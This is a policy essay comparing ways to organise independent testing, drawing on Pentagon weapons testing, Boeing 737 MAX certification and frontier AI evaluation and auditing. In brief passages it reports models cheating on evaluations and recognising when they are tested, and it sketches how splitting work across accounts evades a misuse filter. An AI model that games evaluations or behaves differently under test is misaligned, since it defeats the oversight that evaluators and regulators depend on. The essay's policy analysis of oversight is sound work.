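Programme managers have long complained that DOT&E slows them down. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found few serious disputes over operational testing and only limited increases in cost and time. DOT&E itself had found in 2011 that programmes were usually late because testing had revealed problems with the weapon, not because of the testing itself. DOT&E had an obvious interest in that answer, so GAO's finding is more convincing.

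The distinction matters in any argument about delay. If a test shows that an aircraft needs a longer fuselage, the time spent lengthening it is due to the fault, which would exist without the test. The test itself causes a delay only if the programme has to wait for a range, a report or a trial that yields nothing useful.

Bringing testers in late can make such waiting worse. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans how to acquire a weapon, and then test repeatedly as the design develops. This is different from having fewer testers. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

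### The cuts of 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated 27 May, he wrote that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) put the expected saving at $300 million a year.

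Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. He put Carroll Quade in temporary charge. Quade was then the navy's deputy for test and evaluation, so he came from one of the services whose testing the office oversees.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The critics' letter cites the same review for a fall from 126 to 30, so the two starting figures probably count different things. The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 to 173. Starting from 89 posts, it went from about three programmes per civilian post to nearly six, then to just under four if the number of programmes stayed the same.

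The quality of the oversight suffered too. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that some staff had to take on programmes in fields they did not know. For about two months they also had no access to the central store of test data, which a contractor managed. According to the critics' letter, the office lost the senior civilians who had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

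Only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition were on the office's list in February 2026, and GAO raised the concern that the services might be using the route to avoid testing. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that Congress never explicitly gave the office authority over the route.

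GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it didn't identify a faulty weapon that had reached them because of the cuts. Such evidence could take years to appear. The savings are also unproven, since by May 2026 the department had not given Congress an analysis to support them. It had also missed a deadline to report on how the reorganisation affected testing.

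Congress responded in its defence law for 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. The Secretary is still the first to judge how much is enough.

The office has had a permanent director again since Amy Henninger was sworn in on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's website. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Nominee Favors DT/OT Integration and Increased Automation* reported that, as a nominee, she favoured combining developmental and operational testing. That could bring the testers in earlier, as GAO wants, but with the same risk as at Rechlin that they would review their own work.

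On 30 July the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. POGO has since put the reports in its own archive. The law requires an unclassified version of the report for Congress, and the critics argue that Congress always meant the public to see it. A month after the links were removed, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon was still defending the cuts as a way to save money.

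Congress had protected the director's right to report, but not the staff needed to produce findings, so the Secretary could weaken the office without abolishing it or suppressing a finding. Congress's authority over the office, alongside the Secretary's, still made a difference. GAO investigated, legislators demanded explanations, and some posts returned. By contrast, no outside body could examine Udet's decision to abolish the post of test commander.

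### Ministries that promote and buy AI

The main government evaluators of AI all belong to bodies with other aims.

| Evaluator | What its parent body or owners also want | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Investment by AI companies and wider use of AI in public services | Government budget |
| CAISI | Exports and technological leadership for American companies | Funds approved by Congress |
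| EU AI Office | A stronger European AI industry | EU budget |
| METR | No parent body | Donations |
| Irregular, Gray Swan and other firms | Profit and further contracts | Clients and investors |

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to security risks. On the same day the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. The science department, which runs the institute, was therefore seeking help from a company whose models the institute tested.

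That conflict has not obviously softened the institute's reports. The institute published a detailed account of the Mythos 5 incident, although this embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic. But readers can judge only what it publishes, and would not know if a minister had discouraged it from running a test.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025 and gave it the additional task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI also compares Chinese models with American ones, and its parent department promotes American exports, so an unfavourable report on DeepSeek suits the department. Other researchers can check such a report by downloading DeepSeek's models and repeating the tests, but they cannot do this for the unreleased American models that CAISI tests under private agreements.

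Governments are also customers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A customer has good reason to want honest tests of whether a product works, but less reason to publicise faults in a system it already uses or to restrict an ability it wants for itself. For example, one part of a government may want a model that is good at breaking into computers even if that ability alarms another part.

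The heads of the British and American institutes have less protection than the Pentagon's test director. Neither needs a legislature's approval to take office, and the government can replace them without explaining why to one. A law could give them a fixed term and the right to report directly to Parliament or Congress. Given the cuts at the Pentagon, it would also be sensible to protect the number of technical staff and the budget for several years.

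### Who chooses the evaluator

Developers usually choose the private organisations that test their models. The EU's code of practice generally expects developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators, but lets each developer appoint its own. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, which can keep out incompetent ones. Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, so licensing alone would not stop developers from favouring lenient evaluators.

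Refusing payment from developers removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator, because it still depends on them for access to models. METR stated in 2025 that it had accepted no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had used free access to models and computing credits. A developer can stop inviting an evaluator to test its models, and the public may never learn why. However, METR published unflattering findings about several companies' models and got wider access in 2026 than before.

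A central fund could let developers pay for testing without choosing their evaluators. Developers would contribute in proportion to the testing their models need, and a public body would assign the evaluators. Drug companies already pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration under a 1992 law, but they cannot choose who reviews their drugs. The agency depends on these fees, however, and critics think this makes it too eager to please the industry. A fund for AI testing would need rules to stop developers from threatening to withhold their money.

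Random assignment is harder when very few organisations can do the work, but even with three qualified evaluators, a draw would give each the same chance of the next contract whatever it had reported. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's software and security rules. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, so an evaluator might stay with one developer for two or three years before the next draw.

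A second evaluator could then repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, which would add about 20% to the cost of testing. If their results differ, the two evaluators should compare their methods before anyone imposes a penalty, because the difference may come from how they elicited the model's capabilities rather than from dishonesty.

### Who controls the report and discloses the money

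When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its public report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Removing trade secrets is reasonable, but approval of the whole report also lets a company object to an embarrassing conclusion. An evaluator that expects an objection may write more cautiously.

A narrower contract could let the developer remove only specified kinds of information within a fixed time. The evaluator could still publish its conclusion, disclose that evidence had been removed and say whether that evidence supported the conclusion. If the developer and evaluator disagreed, a government body with access to the full report could decide. An organisation that neither the developer nor the evaluator's parent ministry controls should also keep copies, as POGO's archive of the Pentagon reports has shown.

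Readers also need to know who paid for a test. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, the benchmark behind o3's disputed mathematics score. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only at about the time OpenAI announced that score, because its contract had prevented it from disclosing it earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

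This does not show that OpenAI cheated, and Epoch's own score for o3, which was lower than OpenAI's, did not favour its funder. But knowing about the arrangement would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part and let readers treat the first score with more caution. Epoch admitted that it should have insisted on the right to tell its contributors. A useful disclosure would cover the fee, the contract's restrictions and any free computing.

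## Four ways to divide the work

Disclosing who paid for a test helps readers judge the results, but someone must first decide who will run it. The developer can run the tests and let outsiders review its evidence. The developer's employees can test on a regulator's behalf, as Boeing's do for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Private evaluators can test under a common standard. Or a state centre can run the tests itself, as Rechlin did.

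### Outsiders review the developer's safety case

A developer builds a safety case from the top down, dividing one broad claim into narrower ones until it can support each with evidence. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how to do this for hacking, using a method called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A simplified version might run as follows.

1. Releasing the model will not cause an unacceptable increase in damage from cyberattacks.
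2. Such an increase could come about in only a few ways, for example if the model helped beginners break into company networks.
3. For each of these, there is a proxy task, an exercise that a model would have to manage before it could do the real thing.
4. The model fails the proxy tasks, even when skilled testers try to get the most out of it.

This is an inability argument, in which the model counts as safe only because it can't do the harmful thing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on such arguments and that developers would have to replace them as models improved. Developers would then need to show that something else, such as safeguards and monitoring, would keep a dangerous ability from causing unacceptable harm. Models have now reached that point in hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's cyber range in all 12 attempts, so nobody could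 use that range to argue that the model is incapable.

Reviewers attack a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contains a checklist of them. One common fault is using a word inconsistently. For example, "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, may have a stricter meaning in the main claim than in the claims supporting it. The list of possible attacks may also be incomplete, so one suggestion in the checklist is to include at least one threat absent from the literature.

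*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a recent example, a worked case for a developer called RobotCorp. The case takes an inability argument from Google DeepMind and adds arguments about RobotCorp's control over the model. One defeater in the accompanying table affects two inability claims, because both depend on the same kind of proxy test and neither is supported by an independent evaluation. Some defeaters remain open. Many would defeat an inability argument on its own, but they weaken this case less because it relies mainly on control.

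Two claims that rest on the same test method can both fail if the method is flawed. A reviewer can find weaknesses like this without running any tests, so this kind of review is quick and fairly cheap. But reviewers can't easily notice a bad result that the developer has left out.

### Boeing's employees test for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner before anyone can sell it, and for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. Since 2005 it has let companies organise this work themselves. Boeing appoints, manages and pays about 1,500 employees who act for the FAA. They were meant to handle the familiar, low-risk parts of a design so that the FAA's own staff could examine anything new or critical.

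The certification of the 737 MAX departed far from that idea. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%).

One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the wings met the air. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after much the same failure on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

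The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. A review panel commissioned by the FAA found that the agency had at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for its own staff, then delegated that to Boeing as well. Boeing's managers also stood between the designated employees and the FAA's specialists. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designated employees who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

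Boeing's own testing had produced evidence of the danger. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Several designated employees knew about this test, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. If Boeing had been required to hand over all safety results, the FAA would have received this one even if the company had continued to run every test.

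The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and examined delegation only at Boeing. They acknowledge that American airlines had just one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers were doing most of the certification work. That counts in favour of delegation, though the MAX was in service for only a small part of the period and both of its crashes happened abroad.

In December 2020, Congress made it illegal to put undue pressure on the designated employees, according to Elias (2021) in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. It also repealed two provisions from 2018 that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* reports that the FAA may no longer delegate the review of key safety features and must approve each designated employee itself.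 Later FAA rules require companies to survey these employees anonymously every year and to give them a direct line to the agency, according to Aviation Week's *New Protections In Place For FAA Designees*.

Congress kept the basic framework of delegation, which is standard around the world, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*.

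The FAA has since returned a different job to Boeing, the final check on each finished aircraft. The FAA took over these checks for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA did them in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could do them all. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that their findings had been similar.

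The comparison was a sensible way to decide whether to trust a company's inspectors, and it showed that Boeing's could find what the FAA's found. It is weaker evidence of what they will do once the comparison stops, because Boeing knew about it throughout. The FAA could guard against this by occasionally taking back the inspections for a week without warning.

### Private auditors work to a common standard

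Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of AI companies. Kahn reported its launch in January in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that private auditors do most of the auditing while governments set minimum standards and supervise the auditors. The paper describes four levels of assurance and gives rough cost estimates.

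| Level | Duration | What the auditors could detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Careless practice and selective use of favourable results, in the areas they sample | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Perhaps several million dollars a year |
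| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception by a determined company | Perhaps several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 for the leading ones in the near term. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by the end of that year, if investment began soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at level 1, so a review of a developer's safety argument can also be a modest private audit.

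Unlike ordinary model testing, the proposal would have auditors examine the whole company. An auditor who tested only a company's main product might correctly find it safe but overlook an internal model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Brundage made the same case in an interview with the legal publication Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), where he also discussed the "Volkswagen problem" of companies deceiving their testers.

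Under the proposal, auditors would state which model version and settings each finding applied to, and the finding would lapse when these changed significantly. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should assume the worst about what they could not see. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The proposal bases this body on the board that Congress created to oversee financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

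Brundage and colleagues admit that financial auditing is also a warning, because auditors who depend on a few large clients have missed enormous frauds. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and the field to move away from having those companies pay for their own audits. There are also no generally accepted, detailed criteria for auditing a frontier AI company. Some co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain work if the proposal succeeded. Governments should therefore get cost estimates from elsewhere too, although the co-authors' interest in the proposal doesn't make their argument wrong.

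The EU has already adopted a looser version in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Appendix 3.5, summarised in the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, requires companies that sign the code to have independent external evaluators test their models. A company is exempt if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that a company may show in other ways that it meets the AI Act.

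Both exceptions are reasonable in principle but easy to stretch. A judgement of similar safety rests partly on benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores can have different safeguards. The other exception covers a shortage of evaluators, and a company that starts looking late is more likely to find none. The European think tank interface wanted to excuse a company only after a failed four-week search. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which would be close to a licence.

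### A state centre tests for itself

Rechlin's staff chose many of their own methods and worked on aircraft the state had bought. AISI is the nearest equivalent for AI, although it borrows the models it tests. A state centre can build expensive test ranges, use them for every company's models and draw on secret intelligence about real attackers.

Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and CAISI with finding problems that developers fixed before release, but they would not rely mainly on governments, which struggle to keep specialists and to adapt as fast as the companies do. They also think it unwise to concentrate oversight in one institution. Rechlin's history supports this last point, since a single ministry could ignore or reorganise every test station it had.

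### The four arrangements compared

| | Review of a safety case | Delegation to employees | Private evaluators | State centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | High: the people who know the model run the tests | High: the testers often helped to build the product | Mixed: good specialists exist, but not many | Mixed: it knows about attackers but pays less than companies |
| Access | Limited: reviewers see what the developer includes | Full: the testers already work with the product | Partial: it depends on the contract | Full if the state owns the product, otherwise partial |
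| Timing | Mixed: the developer can test early, but reviewers wait for the written case | Early: testing can begin during design | Usually late: contracts and software take time to arrange | Mixed: standing tests start fast once the developer hands over the model |
| Authority | Low: the developer still decides | High: the regulator can withhold approval | Low, unless a law gives the report consequences | Low for the centre, though its government may have more |
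| Independence | Low for the tests, higher for the review | Low: the company pays and promotes the testers | Medium: the developer often chooses and pays the evaluator | High from the developer, low from the government |

Counting good marks would be a poor way to choose between the arrangements. Delegation gets four good marks and one bad one, but the bad one was a large part of what went wrong with the MAX. The regulator's authority was of little use when the employees with the best access did not pass on what they knew.

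### A possible hacking model, three weeks before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model in 15 working days. In the company's own tests, a version without safeguards broke into a simulated corporate network in 3 of 20 attempts, whereas the previous model always failed. The company concludes that the new model is only slightly dangerous and that its filters will stop most misuse.

It is wrong about both. The testers used agent software written for the previous model, and the new model would succeed in 12 of 20 attempts with better software. The filter examines each account separately, so it misses an attacker who divides the work among several accounts.

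**Review of a safety case.** The company needs about a week to write the case, which leaves the reviewers two weeks. A good reviewer will ask which agent software the testers used and point out that 3 in 20 may be an underestimate. The reviewer can't supply the correct figure, so the company has to repeat the test. The weakness in the filter will probably come up only if somebody asks whether the list of possible attacks is complete.

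**Delegation to employees.** The company's engineers can start the same day and could have the new figure by the end of the week. A regulator that had learned from the Boeing 737 MAX would have its own staff assess the model's hacking ability, because that ability is new and dangerous, and leave routine checks to the employees. It would also require the employees to report every relevant result, including those nobody had asked for. The engineers who designed the filter are probably not the best people to find a way round it.

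**Private evaluators.** Three weeks is long enough for a level 1 audit if the contract already exists. After four days of preparation, the evaluators have 11 days for testing. Because they bring their own agent software, they have a good chance of discovering how capable the model is. If they find nothing, they might use the sample wording from Brundage and colleagues and report "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That sentence would be true even if the model had an ability that takes more skill to bring out.

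The EU code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, a week more than the company has allowed. The company should have given the evaluators an earlier checkpoint, or it should now postpone the release. It could hardly claim that the model is similarly safe to its predecessor, which never got into the network.

**State centre.** If the centre has tested earlier models on its own range, it can compare the new one with them within days. It may also know from police or intelligence work that criminals spread their activity across accounts. But if two other companies are releasing models that month, its staff may have to choose which models to test. And unless a law prevents it, the company can ignore the centre's findings and release the model on schedule.

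All four arrangements have a fair chance of discovering that the model is stronger than the company thinks. The filter is harder to test, and the private evaluators and the state centre have an advantage there because they did not design it. The results won't help if they arrive on day 14 and nobody is willing to move the release date.

### The case for full separation

Under full separation, only outsiders' tests would count towards the decision to release a model. Developers would still test their models to improve them, as aircraft firms tested prototypes before sending them to Rechlin.

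Much of the case rests on incentives. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI companies compete on capability and speed while also judging whether their own models are too risky to release. Managers may press a safety team to narrow its work or approve a model early. An evaluator can affect the result without lying, by no longer looking for problems once the answer is convenient. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat shows how much reports can improve when the tested company no longer chooses or pays the tester.

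Outside testing also makes an honest result more believable. A careful developer and a careless one can both announce that they found no serious risk, and customers can't tell them apart. The careful one has then spent more on safety without gaining any advantage. Brundage and colleagues expect independent audits to give it one, since a careless rival could not get the same audit result just by making the same claim.

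Finally, an outside body can run the same tests on several companies' models, which makes the results easier to compare and may reveal a problem the models share.

But an outside tester also answers to an employer and depends on a budget. Although the FAA's technical experts were independent of Boeing, the House committee found that senior managers at the agency had sometimes overruled them in ways that served Boeing's business interests.

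Even Brundage and colleagues don't propose full separation. They want audits to complement companies' internal work, and much of their auditors' work would be checking evidence that the company has produced.

### The case for a mixed arrangement

Developers know things about a model that outsiders would take weeks to rediscover, if they could at all. Boeing, for example, had the crucial result from the simulator test of MCAS, and the FAA did not. Discarding such evidence because of its source would make the decision worse. A conflict of interest is better handled by requiring the developer to hand over its raw results and letting outsiders repeat a sample of the tests.

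Models also change too often for outsiders to test every version fully. Suppose that ten developers each release two major models and ten smaller updates a year, and that a full evaluation takes ten people four weeks. Testing all 120 releases would take 4,800 person-weeks, which would occupy 100 testers for a year if each took four weeks' leave. If two people instead spent a week checking each update, the total would fall to 1,000 person-weeks. The testers would have almost four-fifths of their time left for difficult cases and for inventing better tests.

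FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford made a similar argument about Boeing in July. He said that with the company doing the final checks again, government inspectors could concentrate on finding defects earlier in manufacturing.

However, the shortage of testers is partly a result of policy. Interface argued that a firm requirement for outside assessment would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market. If governments wait for enough evaluators before requiring evaluations, few people will have a reason to become evaluators. But good testers take time to train, so the requirement would have to expand as more become available.

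Security is a weaker reason for a mixed arrangement. Outsiders with deep access add to the risk of theft, but they can work on the developer's premises, so the risk is more a reason to restrict where they work than to exclude them.

The strongest evidence against a mixed arrangement is how the division of work on the MAX shifted. The FAA kept about two-thirds of the tasks at first, but by the end Boeing was doing nearly nine-tenths. Each transfer may have looked reasonable to an overworked office. An AI regulator would face the same pressure whenever a release was due, and it would probably have fewer experts than the company it was regulating.

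On balance, the mixed arrangement is better, provided that a law or binding contract specifies which questions the developer may not answer alone. Congress did something like this when it barred the FAA from delegating the review of key safety features. For AI, the obvious candidates are questions about abilities that could cause mass harm and the safeguards meant to contain them. Full separation for everything else would occupy scarce testers with questions where a mistake is easy to correct.

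### When a clean result is worse than none

Some critics would object to both arrangements, arguing that nobody yet knows how to test these models properly. METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often, and newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. An official-looking report based on such methods might persuade people to accept a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in finance, where the public believes an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less.

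The charge is partly right, and a short calculation shows when. Let *p* be the probability before the test that a model is dangerous, *s* the chance that the test detects a dangerous model, and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags a safe one. After a clean result, the probability that the model is dangerous is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [ *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) ]

Suppose that *p* is 30%, *f* is 5%, and the company will release the model if the probability falls below 10%.

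| Chance that the test detects a dangerous model | Probability of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 27% |

Without a test, the company would hold the model back. If it believes the test detects 80% of dangerous models, a clean result will persuade it to go ahead. But if the test actually detects only 20%, a clean result barely lowers the chance that the model is dangerous, and the company has made a worse decision than it would have without the test.

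Even the weak test provides a little information when people interpret it correctly, so the harm comes from overrating it. Immature science is a reason to give a clean result less weight, whoever produced it, and to rely more on gradual release and on safeguards that would still work if the test were wrong. It does not justify preferring developers' own evaluations, which use much the same methods and have the same problem.

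Evaluators can also measure how much they miss. A government body could give them a mix of harmless models and models with a known dangerous ability that is hard to bring out, then count how many of the dangerous ones they identify. A precise estimate would require many dangerous models. If an evaluator caught eight out of ten, its measured detection rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.
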